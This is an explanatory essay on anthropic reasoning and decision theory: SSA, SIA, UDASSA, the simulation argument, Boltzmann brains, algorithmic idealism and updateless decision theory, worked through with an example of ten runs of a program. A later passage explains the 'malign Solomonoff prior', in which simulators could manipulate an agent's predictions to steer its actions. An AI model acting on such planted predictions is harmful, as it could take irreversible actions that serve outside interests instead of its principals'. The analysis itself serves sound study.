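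With b bits of noise, the probability of a matching run is 2⁻ᵇ after heads and 1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵇ)¹⁰ after tails. As b grows, a matching run becomes almost ten times as likely after tails as after heads.

| Independent noisy bits in each run | Credence in tails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.666 |
| 2 | 0.791 |
| 3 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.897 |
| 10 | 0.909 |

Neal holds that Beauty should answer 1/3, because two awakenings give her exact experiences two chances to occur. Her heartbeat will differ between Monday and Tuesday, and a fly on the wall may crawl up on one day and down on the other. In the case where SIA gives 10/11, ten bits of such detail are enough to bring the result within a thousandth of that figure.

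An instance that sees a 1 makes the same calculation, so before the bit arrives, G can foresee that its credence in tails will rise from 0.50 to 0.67 whatever the bit turns out to be. This is a problem because an agent that knows what its credence will be after seeing the evidence would normally adopt that credence now. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes the same drift over several minutes, as copies of one person accumulate different experiences. If G deleted the bit from its memory, its credence would fall back to 0.50.

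Neal can reply that people never have exactly identical experiences, so nobody starts at the top of the table. He considers perfectly matching awakenings arguably impossible in principle. But ten machines running the same deterministic program only need to receive the same data to produce them.

Very large universes cause a different problem. Tomasik points out that if a universe is so big that every possible set of memories occurs somewhere in it, a match is certain, so the existence of a match can't help decide between theories that posit such universes. Neal restricts the method to universes too small to contain exact duplicates of an observer, but the method still favours larger universes, because a match is more likely in them. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) aims to remove this tendency by adding a sampling step, in which the agent treats its memories as one of the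 sets of memories the universe produced. If the sample includes only the runs of G, the noisy bit is 0 with probability 1/2 whichever way the coin lands, so the credence in tails stays at 1/2, as it does under SSA.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom thinks a case like that of the nine simulators may be real. In 2003 he argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisation at our stage survives to develop vast computing power, almost none that does runs many simulations of people like its ancestors, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If there are R simulated people for every unsimulated one, a person who divides credence equally among being each of them has credence R/(R + 1) in being simulated. For G after tails, R is 9 and the credence is 0.9.

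SSA and SIA diverge when R is uncertain. Before learning how the coin fell, G's credence in being simulated is 0.45 under SSA and 9/11, about 0.82, under SIA. With a billion simulators instead of nine, the credence under SSA rises only to 0.50, because heads still has probability one half, while the credence under SIA rises to almost 1. By analogy, a follower of SSA can keep whatever confidence she had that civilisations don't run such simulations. A follower of SIA is less able to do so, although SIA also favours hypotheses with many unsimulated people, which lower the ratio.

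The argument is less secure for people than for G, for two reasons. First, Elga's principle covers only indistinguishable predicaments, and most simulated people would lead lives unlike ours, so Bostrom needs a broader form of indifference. Second, people have to estimate what future computers could do, and if they are simulated, all their evidence about computers comes from inside the simulation. G doesn't have this problem because its inputs describe the set-up accurately. Carlsmith prefers versions of the argument that don't rely on such empirical assumptions.

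Elga explains why a hypothesis of this kind is harder to dismiss than ordinary scepticism. In a story he credits to Hartry Field, a maintenance man is dusting brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them experiences is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man suspects that he is one of those brains, he need only doubt his place in the world, not his beliefs about what it contains. On Elga's principle, he has no right to favour the view that he is outside the vats.

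### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

All these rules assume that "Which instance am I?" has an answer that the agent doesn't know. Some critics deny this. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues that the standard puzzles have nothing to do with observers. If you hold a green ball that came from a group of either three or 5,000, the intuition that it probably came from the larger group is just as strong as when the groups consist of people and you are one of them. Burock says the difficulty in both cases is that nobody has specified how the selection took place.

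Burock illustrates this with wolves. If two packs of different sizes roam a forest and you spot a wolf at random, it more likely belongs to the larger pack. But if the forest contains only one pack, which is equally likely to have five wolves or ten, and a guide was going to show you a wolf in any case, seeing one is no evidence of the pack's size. Burock thinks SIA fits the first case and that the presumptuous philosopher wrongly applies it to the second. G's position is like the second case, since something runs G whichever way the coin falls, so on his view G's credence in tails should stay at 1/2. This repeats the reply to the companion argument and has the same limit. It explains why G and its companion might reason differently, but not why G should ignore a conclusion that the companion reached from the same facts.

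Burock also rejects dividing credence after tails. He argues that standard probability treats indistinguishable outcomes as one, so ten identical runs should carry no more weight than a single run. This is too strong as a general claim about probability. If a technician picks one of the ten machines at random, she has a 1/10 chance of picking the robot, even though all ten are in the same computational state. Burock can answer that the technician makes a real selection, whereas nothing selects which instance G is. But people reasonably assign a credence of 1/2 to an unknown digit of π being even, although nothing selects that digit.

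Burock's last example involves two robots switched on in different parts of a library. One finds a map marked "You are here" and updates the variable that stores its location. Burock concludes that such statements need no special first-person knowledge. This removes any mystery about consciousness, but the variable had no value before the robot found the map, and the robot could have known the library's entire layout without being able to fill it in. Self-locating uncertainty in this sense is ordinary for a machine. G is unusual because its ten instances will always write the same thing. If G's rule is to write "simulator", nine instances are right after tails and one is wrong, and no rule based on their inputs could make all ten right.

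Tomasik came to think this shows a mistake in the question. In a later addition to his essay, he says that most of his earlier reasoning was partly confused and that one should think of oneself as all of one's copies at once. On this view, G could not assign a credence to being the robot rather than a simulator, because after tails it would be all ten. Its credence in each outcome of the toss would be its prior of 1/2. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* similarly concludes that such probabilities are not a coherent concept and that cases with several copies should be treated as problems in decision theory.

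An agent can easily give up the question of which instance it is only while the instances share the same future. Suppose the experimenter will switch off the simulators in an hour and leave the robot running. On Tomasik's view, after tails G will both stop and continue, and it can know this without knowing which instance it is. But G may have to decide now how much of the hour to spend on plans that only the robot could carry out. Without a credence in being the robot, it needs some other way to weigh the one run that will continue against the nine that won't.

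## Weighting instances by how long it takes to describe them

UDASSA, a theory of anthropic reasoning, gives G such a weight. It counts an instance for more when it takes fewer bits to describe the instance's world and find the instance there. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, apparently reinvented it in 2011, after Dai had given it up.

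In the name UDASSA, UD stands for the universal distribution, another name for the Solomonoff prior, and ASSA stands for the absolute self-selection assumption. Finney (2005) presents ASSA in *UD + ASSA* as a version of SSA that samples observer-moments instead of observers. An agent that follows UDASSA reasons as if its present moment were drawn from all possible observer-moments, with probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior.

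### A program for the world and an address within it

A program could print an observer-moment by listing its contents bit by bit. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight comes instead from programs with two parts. One part, W, generates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other, A, picks out the observer. If this is right, the weight of a moment m is approximately

$$w(m) = \sum_{(W,A)\,\to\,m} 2^{-(\ell(W)+\ell(A))}$$

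where the sum covers every pair of world and address that outputs m. The address does the work of a bridge rule, but its length now also determines which of several identical runs the agent should expect to be. If a world takes 1,000 bits and an instance's address takes 200, that instance contributes 2⁻¹²⁰⁰. A duplicate with another 200-bit address doubles the total, while a duplicate whose address takes 210 bits adds only a thousandth.

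Finney concluded that "copies count", even exact ones, because each new copy gives random programs another way to output the same moment. That holds if each new copy gets its own address without making the others longer, which is not true of some ways of writing addresses.

### The ten-run example under different addresses

In the ten-run example, specifying the result of a fair coin takes one bit, whether it lands heads or tails. If the heads world and the tails world are otherwise equally simple, only the addresses affect G's credence.

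Suppose the address is an index. The program lists every machine that runs G and takes the one with a given number. After heads, the list has a single entry, so the program needs no number. After tails, choosing among ten entries takes log₂(10), or about 3.32, bits, which gives each run a tenth of the weight of the run after heads. Together the ten runs have the same weight as that one run, so G's credence in tails is 1/2.

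If the address is a physical location, and all eleven locations take the same number of bits to describe, then each location has the same weight. Ten of the eleven follow tails, so the credence in tails is 10/11.

Locations need not be equally easy to describe. If each simulator takes 3 bits more than the robot, it has an eighth of the robot's weight, and

$$P(\text{tails}) = \frac{1 + 9 \times 2^{-3}}{1 + \left(1 + 9 \times 2^{-3}\right)} = \frac{2.125}{3.125} = 0.68$$

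| How the program finds the run | Tails | Being the robot | Being the robot, given tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index among the runs of G | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Locations of equal length | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Simulators cost 3 bits more than the robot | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The top row matches SSA with a reference class of G's runs, and the middle row matches SIA. But UDASSA's credence does not always fall between theirs. If the simulators took 3 bits fewer to describe than the robot, the credence in tails would be 73/74, or about 0.99, which is higher than SIA's.

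Both kinds of address belong in the same sum, so the shorter kind dominates. If indexing takes 30 bits, not counting the number itself, and a location takes 40, G's credence in tails is 0.502. If those lengths are swapped, it is 0.909. It isn't obvious which is shorter. A program that lists the runs of G has to identify them, so it needs something like G's source code and a standard for what counts as running it. A program that uses locations needs neither, but it has to specify how to read G's inputs from the matter at that location.

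The highest price that a self-interested instance should pay for a ticket therefore ranges from 0.50 to 0.91, depending on how the shortest program is written. Further input would not help G find out how it is written, since all these programs print the same inputs. The choice of universal machine matters for the same reason. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *UDASSA* calls the theory universal because its likelihood ratio to any other sampling rule has a bound that depends only on that rule's complexity. But a bound of 10 bits allows a factor of 1,024, and SSA and SIA differ by only a factor of ten in this example.

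### Infinite worlds and thicker computers

Unequal weights work better when there are infinitely many runs, because no one can divide a credence equally among infinitely many positions. Suppose a run's address is its number, written in a code that uses 1 bit for run 1, 3 bits each for runs 2 and 3, 5 bits each for runs 4 to 7, and so on. The robot is run 1. After heads, the total weight is 0.5. After tails, the weights of the ten runs add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.023, or about 0.90, so G's credence in tails is 0.64. With infinitely many simulators, the total after tails is exactly 1, and the credence rises only to 2/3. The presumptuous philosopher would likewise gain little confidence from the later trillions of observers, because their addresses are long.

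UDASSA also assigns weights when it is unclear how many runs there are. Suppose a computer two atoms thick could be split into two working computers, each one atom thick. If splitting it creates a second run, that run should begin at some moment, but it is hard to say when. Supporters of UDASSA avoid this question by counting addresses. Each layer of the thick computer already has its own address, so the thick computer has twice the weight of a thin one, and splitting it doesn't change the total weight. In the last row of the table, making the simulators eight times as thick would cancel their 3-bit disadvantage and raise the credence in tails to 10/11.

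This reasoning assumes that addresses work like coordinates. Suppose a thick computer will lose a layer if a coin lands heads. With coordinates, the program running on it should favor tails 2 to 1, because heads would eliminate half of its addresses. But an address could give the computer's location at an earlier time and include instructions for following it from there. Losing a layer would hardly lengthen those instructions, so the odds would stay close to even. If the computer split into two working halves, the instructions would need an extra bit to say which half to follow.

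### Boltzmann brains

In some cosmological models, the universe lasts almost forever in a state of thermal disorder. In that time, random fluctuations would occasionally assemble matter into a working brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. If these brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, Elga's principle implies that you are probably one of them. But then your belief in the cosmological model would also rest on false memories, so you would no longer have good reason to accept the conclusion.

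UDASSA seems to solve the problem by giving less weight to brains with longer addresses. The waiting time for a particular brain to assemble by chance grows exponentially with the number of its atoms, so the number of bits needed to write down when it appears is roughly proportional to that number. An ordinary brain on a planet has a far shorter address. Even an infinite number of Boltzmann brains would add almost no weight, for the same reason that infinitely many simulators add little to tails.

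A shorter program can find a Boltzmann brain, however. It locates the ordinary brain, then searches the later disorder for the first exact match. If the search instruction takes 20 bits, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of the ordinary brain's weight. That is small enough to ignore for most purposes, but much larger than the first estimate. The weight also depends on the universal machine. On a machine that performs such searches by default, the Boltzmann brain could have a shorter program than the ordinary brain, and no observation would correct this, since both brains have had the same experiences so far.

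### Identical runs with unequal weights

The feature that handles infinite worlds is harder to accept in small ones. The length of a simulator's address affects an instance's credence that it is in that simulator, but makes no difference to what happens inside. In the last row of the table, an instance that learned the coin had landed tails would have a credence of 0.47 in being the robot, so it would pay 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is the robot. All ten instances would buy a ticket. The robot would gain 0.60 and the other nine would lose 0.40 each, for a combined loss of 3.

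A defender can reply that nobody knows the shortest addresses, so an agent should spread its credence about equally when nothing obvious favours one run. That would be sensible, but the equal weights would then come from the agent's ignorance, and UDASSA would contribute very little. UDASSA also doesn't settle the toss, where the answer depends on whether the agent guesses that addresses work like an index or like locations. As the weights become more equal, UDASSA more closely resembles SIA, including its bias towards crowded universes.

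Another reply is that the weights measure how much the agent cares about each run, so it cares more about runs that are easier to describe. This removes the puzzle of how a description could affect which run one is, but someone who gives this reply must explain why the agent should care less about a person whose location takes more bits to write down.

Critics also doubt that programs divide into a world and an address. The shortest program might use the same bits for both, for example by reading the code for the laws of physics a second time as a set of coordinates. It would then favour whatever is at those coordinates. Even if the two parts are separate, it is unclear why the address should lead to an observer. "The state of this particle" looks shorter than any instruction that finds a brain and reads out its experiences. Finney acknowledges that the theory seems to suggest you might be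 a table or the number 3. He responds by considering only objects whose nature and complexity resemble our own, which brings back something like a reference class.

### Why Dai abandoned the view

Dai (2019), in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, reposted objections he had sent to the mailing list in 2007. One is about what the credence is for. A mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. Every copy then guesses whether the die shows 0, and since the copies are identical and deterministic, they all give the same answer. If the answer is right, he will support your family financially.

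Across the ten equally likely results, there are 91 runs after a 0 and 9 after the other nine numbers combined, so the ASSA gives a credence of 0.91 in 0. Dai would still answer "not 0", because the number of copies doesn't affect the outcome he cares about, and that answer supports his family in nine times as many universes.

Commenters offered two ways to reconcile the theory with this answer. One argued that the credence should be 0.1, because it takes extra bits to specify which copy you are. Those bits are the index again, so the argument works only if the shortest addresses are indexes. Another accepted 0.91 but noted that the family is paid once per universe, not once per copy. Each of the 91 copies is then responsible for 1/91 of a payment, so guessing 0 is worth 0.91/91 = 0.01, against 0.09 for guessing another number. That gives the right answer, but only by dividing out the copies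 that raised the credence. Neither reply undermines Dai's point that an agent doesn't need the credence if it knows how likely each outcome is and how much it cares about each.

The other objections are to the universal distribution itself. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argues that an objective measure would need a uniquely suitable universal machine, and that nobody knows what could justify the choice. Finney had called the machine "arbitrary" and relied on the fact that any two universal distributions agree to within a constant factor. But the rows of the table also differ only by a constant factor.

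Dai also pointed out that computation is a small part of mathematics. A measure built from programs gives no weight to a universe containing a device that solves problems no computer can solve. He worried that an AI with this prior would never accept that such a device existed, whatever it observed. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but then he had to choose a set theory, and some conceivable structures still didn't fit. Bruno Marchal, another member of the list, replied that even a simple formal system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove this and still give no weight to the hypothesis that its own world contains any.

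Dai came to treat measure as an indication of how much one cares about an outcome, which allows measure to be subjective. He replaced UDASSA with updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates its choices without first working out which copy it is.

### Simulators that take advantage of short addresses

If shorter addresses carry more weight, an agent can gain weight by making its address shorter. For example, a civilisation that built the largest monument in its universe would have a short address, and so would anyone standing beside the monument. An experimenter could raise G's credence in tails by announcing that he will set up the simulators next to such a monument if the coin lands tails, even though this doesn't affect the coin.

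Any agent that predicts with the Solomonoff prior is exposed to a more serious version of this, whether or not it accepts UDASSA. Suppose beings in a universe with very simple laws simulate the agent's world and record the agent's inputs at a place in their universe that takes few bits to describe. A program that runs their universe and reads from that place prints exactly what the agent has seen. If that program is shorter than the true physics plus the true bridge, the agent becomes confident that it is in the simulation. The simulators can then choose what it expects to see next, such as a large reward following an action that serves their interests. Researchers who worry about this call the Solomonoff prior "malign".

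The earlier figures for physics and bridge, 1,000 and 2,000 bits, show what the simulators have to achieve. Say their universe takes 400 bits to describe and their recording place takes 150. They probably record the inputs of many agents, so let s be the share of their output that goes to this one. The simulation hypothesis beats the true one if

$$2^{-550} \times s > 2^{-3000}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > 2^{-2450}$$

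Simulators who chose agents in proportion to the Solomonoff prior would give this agent a share of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰ and would lose by 550 bits. To win, they have to raise its share by a factor of more than 2⁵⁵⁰ by concentrating on agents worth influencing. They might be able to do this, because much of the 2,000-bit bridge may distinguish the agent's camera from all the other matter in its universe, and simulators looking for powerful agents can ignore most of that matter.

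The argument assumes, among other things, that some very simple universe produces intelligent life with enough computing power to simulate ours. The prior ignores running time, so that universe can be as large and slow as necessary, but nobody knows whether laws that simple give rise to life. Penalising running time would weaken the argument only if the penalty were severe. A logarithmic penalty adds only about ten bits when a computation takes a thousand times as long.

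The inhabitants must also want to influence other universes and be able to work out which agents there use the Solomonoff prior. We can only guess at their motives, and groups with different aims might push the agent in different directions. The inhabitants also have to guess which universal machine the agent uses, because that determines which places in their universe have short addresses. If the agent's designers picked the machine arbitrarily, the inhabitants must spread their effort over many candidates, which lowers s.

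The true hypothesis may be able to use the same shortcut. A program could run the real physics and then select "the most influential agent that uses this prior", which might replace most of the bridge. The program has to include this criterion, whereas the simulators can work it out for themselves. But in the example the simulators start 550 bits behind, so they have no advantage if the criterion takes fewer than 550 bits to state.

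It is also unclear whether this would affect any real system. A physical computer can't run whole universes to see what their inhabitants record, although a capable one might reason about such simulators without running them. An agent that sees the simulators make a false prediction will discard the hypothesis, which limits how often it can be misled, but a single mistake could do harm if it leads to an irreversible action. Finally, an agent might believe that it is probably simulated and still choose as if it were not, because more depends on what the unsimulated run does. This resembles Dai's answer in the die example, where the family's interests outweigh the number of copies.

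### Algorithmic idealism

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, keeps the preference for short descriptions but drops addresses. He starts from the question of what one should expect to experience next. In his example, a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run the result on a computer asks the doctor, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor replies that there is nothing to be uncertain about, because there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later. Nobody could test a yes or no from outside, because the simulated person will report having woken up either way.

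Müller sees this as an example of what he calls Restriction A, the claim that physical theories do not, and sometimes cannot, give joint predictions for the future observations of all agents. The restriction can apply to a single agent, such as the patient. It also applies to someone worried about Boltzmann brains, since cosmology may supply the number of such brains, but deriving a credence from that number also requires Elga's principle.

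The restriction arises for four agents in a quantum thought experiment. Two experimenters in sealed laboratories each measure one particle of an entangled pair, and two more outside measure the laboratories as a whole. If the outside results violate a certain inequality, no single probability distribution can cover what all four people see, unless we give up locality or the assumption that experimenters choose their measurements freely. Without such a distribution, the four can't all work out what to expect by first forming beliefs about the whole world and then looking up their own part.

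Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that everything there is to say about an agent at a given moment, including its past and future, depends on its "self state", an abstract pattern such as the information in a brain. The self state has no location, although many physical objects may represent it. The second is that the probability of an agent moving from one self state to another is the probability that a universal method of induction would assign.

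In a preliminary version called the bit model, a self state is a finite string of bits that grows by one bit at a time. The probability that the next bit is b is

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}$$

where M is the Solomonoff prior. Müller counts as predictions only those results that hold for every universal machine, so the model rarely gives exact figures. He also admits that it is unrealistic in assuming that nothing is ever forgotten.

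The theory predicts that an external world will seem to exist, although it does not assume one. For any computable process μ, the agent's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability at least 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Agents should therefore often find that their experiences fit a world with simple laws.

On this view, ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains both merely represent your self state, so you are neither. You can still ask whether your next experience will be typical of one or the other. Induction extends the regularities in your memories, so you should expect life on Earth to continue, however many Boltzmann brains there are. For the same reason, you can't conclude that you are probably simulated just because there are many simulated people.

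Müller concludes that if a simulation runs without outside interference, switching it off leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected. Given their self states, the simulated world is still the best prediction of what comes next, so they continue to experience it. He compares the simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. If someone outside interferes, perhaps by inserting a giant rabbit that the simulated laws can't explain, the simulated figure reacts with surprise, but the original inhabitant will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit. Müller calls the figure that remains a "changeling". It may well be conscious, but what happens to it no longer matches what its earlier self should have expected.

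The second postulate, that there will always be another self state, assumes part of this result. The bit model also normalises away the missing probability that some of AIXI's defenders interpret as death. An agent in this model can't stop having experiences, so the model is not independent evidence that the inhabitants survive.

In the ten-run example, G's self state is the same in all eleven positions, and asking which one it occupies would be a mistake. If G's inputs will soon reveal the result of the toss, and its memory contains good evidence that such coins are fair, it should expect tails with probability about 1/2, whether there are nine simulators or nine billion. If the experimenter plans to switch off the simulators in an hour and leave the robot running, G should expect its ordinary inputs to continue and can spend the whole hour planning for the robot.

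### The realist's objections

In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, July 2026), Müller defends the theory against Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external physical world. They call the paper an adversarial collaboration.

McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If selves exist in addition to self states and move between them, a friend's self could move into a Boltzmann brain's experience while you kept talking to the friend's body, and it would be unclear who, if anyone, was still there. Similarly, if surgeons moved the two halves of a patient's brain into separate bodies, the self would go to one body and leave the other without a self. If selves are instead just series of connected states, something has to connect them. Realists can appeal to continuity in space and time, but patterns with no location don't have it. Similarity between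 states isn't enough, because your present state has many possible successors, including one in which you read on and one in which you throw the paper down.

Müller replies that the theory needs no selves. In his example, someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates each resulting person, for n rounds in total, producing 2ⁿ people. All of them are equally conscious, and no external fact determines which one Alice became. The probabilities describe what she should expect before the duplication. He compares this to quantum theory, which physicists use successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean.

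The comparison with quantum probabilities is of limited help because physicists can check those against frequencies that anyone can record, whereas in Alice's case every outcome occurs, so an outside observer has no frequency to count. Müller accepts this but says that each final copy can still judge whether its history is typical. Copies with atypical histories will reject the theory. Müller can answer only that Alice was unlikely to become one of them, which is the claim McQueen finds unclear.

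McQueen also objects to the treatment of Boltzmann brains. A self state includes information the agent isn't aware of. In one of Müller's examples, an insect's nervous system registers the edge of a table that the insect has not noticed, and this makes a fall likely. A Boltzmann brain might similarly contain traces of the disorder around it, in which case induction would predict that it is about to disintegrate. McQueen considers it ad hoc to exclude such traces from the self state.

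Müller answers that disordered surroundings are almost always uncorrelated with the brain, so the brain contains no useful information about them. If the brain's next hundred bits come from random radiation, the shortest way to describe them is to list them, which makes any particular sequence very improbable. But there are many such sequences, so his conclusion depends on a further result in the bit model that ordinary experiences are more probable than all of them combined. He concedes that some self states would mislead an agent who knew only their conscious part, but thinks every physical theory with observers allows for this. His reply covers typical Boltzmann brains. A brain that did contain traces of the disorder would have a different self state from yours, but McQueen still worries that you can't tell from your conscious experience which of these states you are in.

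## Choosing one policy for every instance

Under most of the theories so far, G first forms a credence and then chooses. Dai's objections to UDASSA suggest reversing this order. G's programmer can compare the rules G might follow by their results across everything that runs G, then write the best one into G's code.

If the rule is to buy a ticket at price x, a programmer who adds up the winnings of all instances expects

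$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}x$$

which is positive as long as x is below 10/11, about 0.91. A programmer who averages over the instances expects ½(1 − x) − ½x and stops at 0.50. The choice between adding and averaging is a question of value. Both programmers use the coin's even odds, and neither needs a credence in being the robot.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) described the first version of what became updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent knows its own source code S and receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data. It treats the physical universe as a program that calls S somewhere. If S returned "buy" on input X, every part of the universe that feeds X to S would get "buy" back, so the agent judges an output by its combined effects in all those places. It doesn't know which program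 the universe is, so it needs a probability for each candidate and a utility for each way the candidates might run. It also has to predict how a candidate would run if S gave a particular output. Dai assigned this prediction to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and left its workings as an open problem.

The agent never updates its probabilities on X, which can make a large difference. In Dai's main example, counterfactual mugging, an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, the predictor asks for the $100. After tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent whose rule is to pay when asked ends up with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, compared with $100 if its rule is to refuse. The main alternatives to UDT are evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, which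 counts only what an action brings about. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that agents following either theory would see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay, but would refuse once the coin had landed heads.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, because its rule may give different outputs for different inputs. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one by one from an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability that the next ball is red and earns a score for accuracy. The rule with the best average score over all possible draw orders gives 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as Bayes' rule does.

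McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of a later version, which chooses a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs:

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here M(f, E) is the probability of the history E if the agent uses f, and U(E) is the value of that history. The agent finds the f with the highest expected utility and returns f(X). This matters when instances with different inputs have to coordinate. Suppose one instance sees a 1, another sees a 2, and they win a prize only if one answers A and the other B. An agent that considers only the input 1 has no reason to prefer either letter, so it helps to choose the whole mapping f, which sets both answers at once.

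### Anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) derives similar results from three principles. First, an agent can commit its future self to a decision, unless that self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Second, how agents came to be in their situation makes no difference if their choices, probabilities and outcomes are the same. Instances that never had a common predecessor should therefore act as if one had committed them to a decision. Third, two situations call for the same decision if they allow the same combinations of linked decisions and each combination gives each agent the same utility in both situations. Only selfish agents need the third principle. Armstrong concedes that a causal decision theorist might reject it as disguised evidential reasoning, and suggests that selfish agents could accept it as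 a deal that benefits them all.

Under these principles, Sleeping Beauty should pay up to 2/3 for a coupon that pays 1 on tails if she adds up the winnings from her awakenings, and up to 1/2 if she averages them. These prices correspond to G's 10/11 and 1/2. If an averaging agent also cares about K other people, its price in the ten-run example follows the same formula as SSA's credence with K other observers in the reference class. Armstrong therefore treats choosing a reference class as closely analogous to choosing whom to care about.

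How much a selfish instance should pay depends on what it counts as itself. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the ten machines at random to run G after heads. If an instance cares only about its own machine's account, that account loses x in a tenth of the heads cases and gains 1 − x in every tails case, so the instance should pay up to 10/11. If it regards whatever runs G after heads as itself, it loses x in every heads case and should pay at most 0.50.

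Armstrong also reinterprets the presumptuous philosopher. Suppose the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion trillion. A selfish philosopher of the second kind bets at even odds. One who adds up all the philosophers' winnings accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because each win in the larger universe happens that many times, so the odds no longer reflect implausible confidence about cosmology. Tomasik similarly says that altruists have a practical reason to act as if the universe is very large, since they and their copies could do more good in it.

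The doomsday argument also has a counterpart. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and 100 times as many people will live if it does. One coupon pays if humanity survives, and another pays if an unrelated coin lands heads. An agent that averages over everyone values the coin coupon about 50 times as highly as the survival coupon, because a payment barely changes the average of a huge population. The agent therefore bets as if extinction were likely, even though it still assigns survival a probability of one half.

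Armstrong extends anthropic decision theory to agents that aren't identical by introducing self-confirming linkings. A linking restricts which combinations of decisions the agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if believing it leads them to make it true. Suppose that at each of her two awakenings, Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 0.05 above its face value. She can safely believe that she will make the same decision at both awakenings if the price is below 2/3 or above 2/3 + 0.05, but not if it is in between. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. Armstrong presents this extension as a practical way to secure gains, not as the ideal theory of rationality. It is incomplete because agents with different interests must also agree on how to divide the gains.

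### Counting the same runs twice

An agent can go wrong by combining a policy-style calculation with an anthropic credence. Suppose an instance has SIA's credence of 10/11 in tails and also reasons that if it buys, all ten instances will. It expects

$$\tfrac{10}{11}\times 10(1-x) - \tfrac{1}{11}x$$

and will pay up to 100/101, about 0.99. The ten runs have entered the calculation twice, once in the credence and again in the winnings. At a price of 0.95, each instance thinks that buying is worth about 0.37, yet a rule of buying at that price loses 0.225 on average.

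The table compares four agents that care about the combined winnings. The causal agents count only the ticket they buy themselves, while the evidential agents count every ticket their choice indicates.

| Credence and decision theory | Highest price | Can a bookmaker guarantee a loss? |
|---|---|---|
| SSA and causal | 0.50 | Yes |
| SIA and causal | 10/11, about 0.91 | No |
| SSA and evidential | 10/11, about 0.91 | No |
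| SIA and evidential | 100/101, about 0.99 | Yes |

A bookmaker can exploit the agent in the last row. Before the toss, he finds a run of G and offers it an even-money bet of 0.70 on heads, which the agent considers fair. After the toss, he sells every instance a ticket at 0.95. If the coin lands heads, the agent wins 0.70 on the bet and loses 0.95 on the ticket, a net loss of 0.25. If it lands tails, the agent loses 0.70 on the bet and gains 0.50 from the ten tickets, a net loss of 0.20.

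The agent in the first row will sell tickets at 0.51, since it believes each one has an even chance of costing it 0.49. The bookmaker first bets the agent 2 at even money, with the agent backing tails. After heads, the agent loses 2 and keeps 0.51. After tails, it wins 2 but loses 0.49 on each of ten tickets, for a net loss of 2.90. In both schemes, the bookmaker has to offer the same deal to every instance, because an offer made only to the robot would identify it.

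In *Putting a Value on Beauty*, Briggs (2010) proves the general result that causal decision theorists who answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and evidential decision theorists who answer 1/2 are immune to such sure losses, while the opposite pairings are vulnerable. The proof assumes that the agent is certain to bet the same way at every indistinguishable awakening, that its choice gives no evidence about how the coin landed, and that betting has no effects beyond the payoffs.

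*EDT with updating double counts* describes a case of double counting outside the Sleeping Beauty problem. An agent thinks a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, until a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time reports that it is true. The agent's credence rises to 0.99. If many copies of the agent are using such calculators, an evidential agent may also reason that 99 per cent of them will see this answer if the statement is true and only 1 per cent if it is false. It then counts the calculator's reliability twice and bets at 99 × 99 to 1, as if it were 99.99 per cent sure. An agent that chooses its policy in advance counts the reliability only once, as the share of copies that see the answer, so it bets at the sensible odds of 99 to 1.

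Removing SIA's extra weight isn't always enough to protect an evidential agent. The following case uses the payoffs from an example in Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017). Three situations are equally likely. In the first two, one instance of G runs, and it sees a white wall in the first and a blue wall in the second. In the third, two instances run, and one sees a white wall and the other a blue wall. Answering "left" pays 3 in the first two situations, and answering "right" pays each instance 2 in the third. Always answering "left" earns 2 on average, while always answering "right" earns 4/3.

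An instance that sees white can rule out the second situation. Briggs's rule for halfers then assigns a credence of 1/2 to each of the other two. If the instance also takes its answer as evidence of what G says on seeing blue, "right" appears to be worth ½ × 4 = 2 and "left" only ½ × 3 = 1.5. It therefore answers "right", which is the worse policy. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) argues that evidential agents face a sure loss in one variant of Sleeping Beauty whether they are halfers or thirders. A commenter on the double-counting post concludes that evidential agents should not update on empirical evidence at all, which amounts to choosing a policy.

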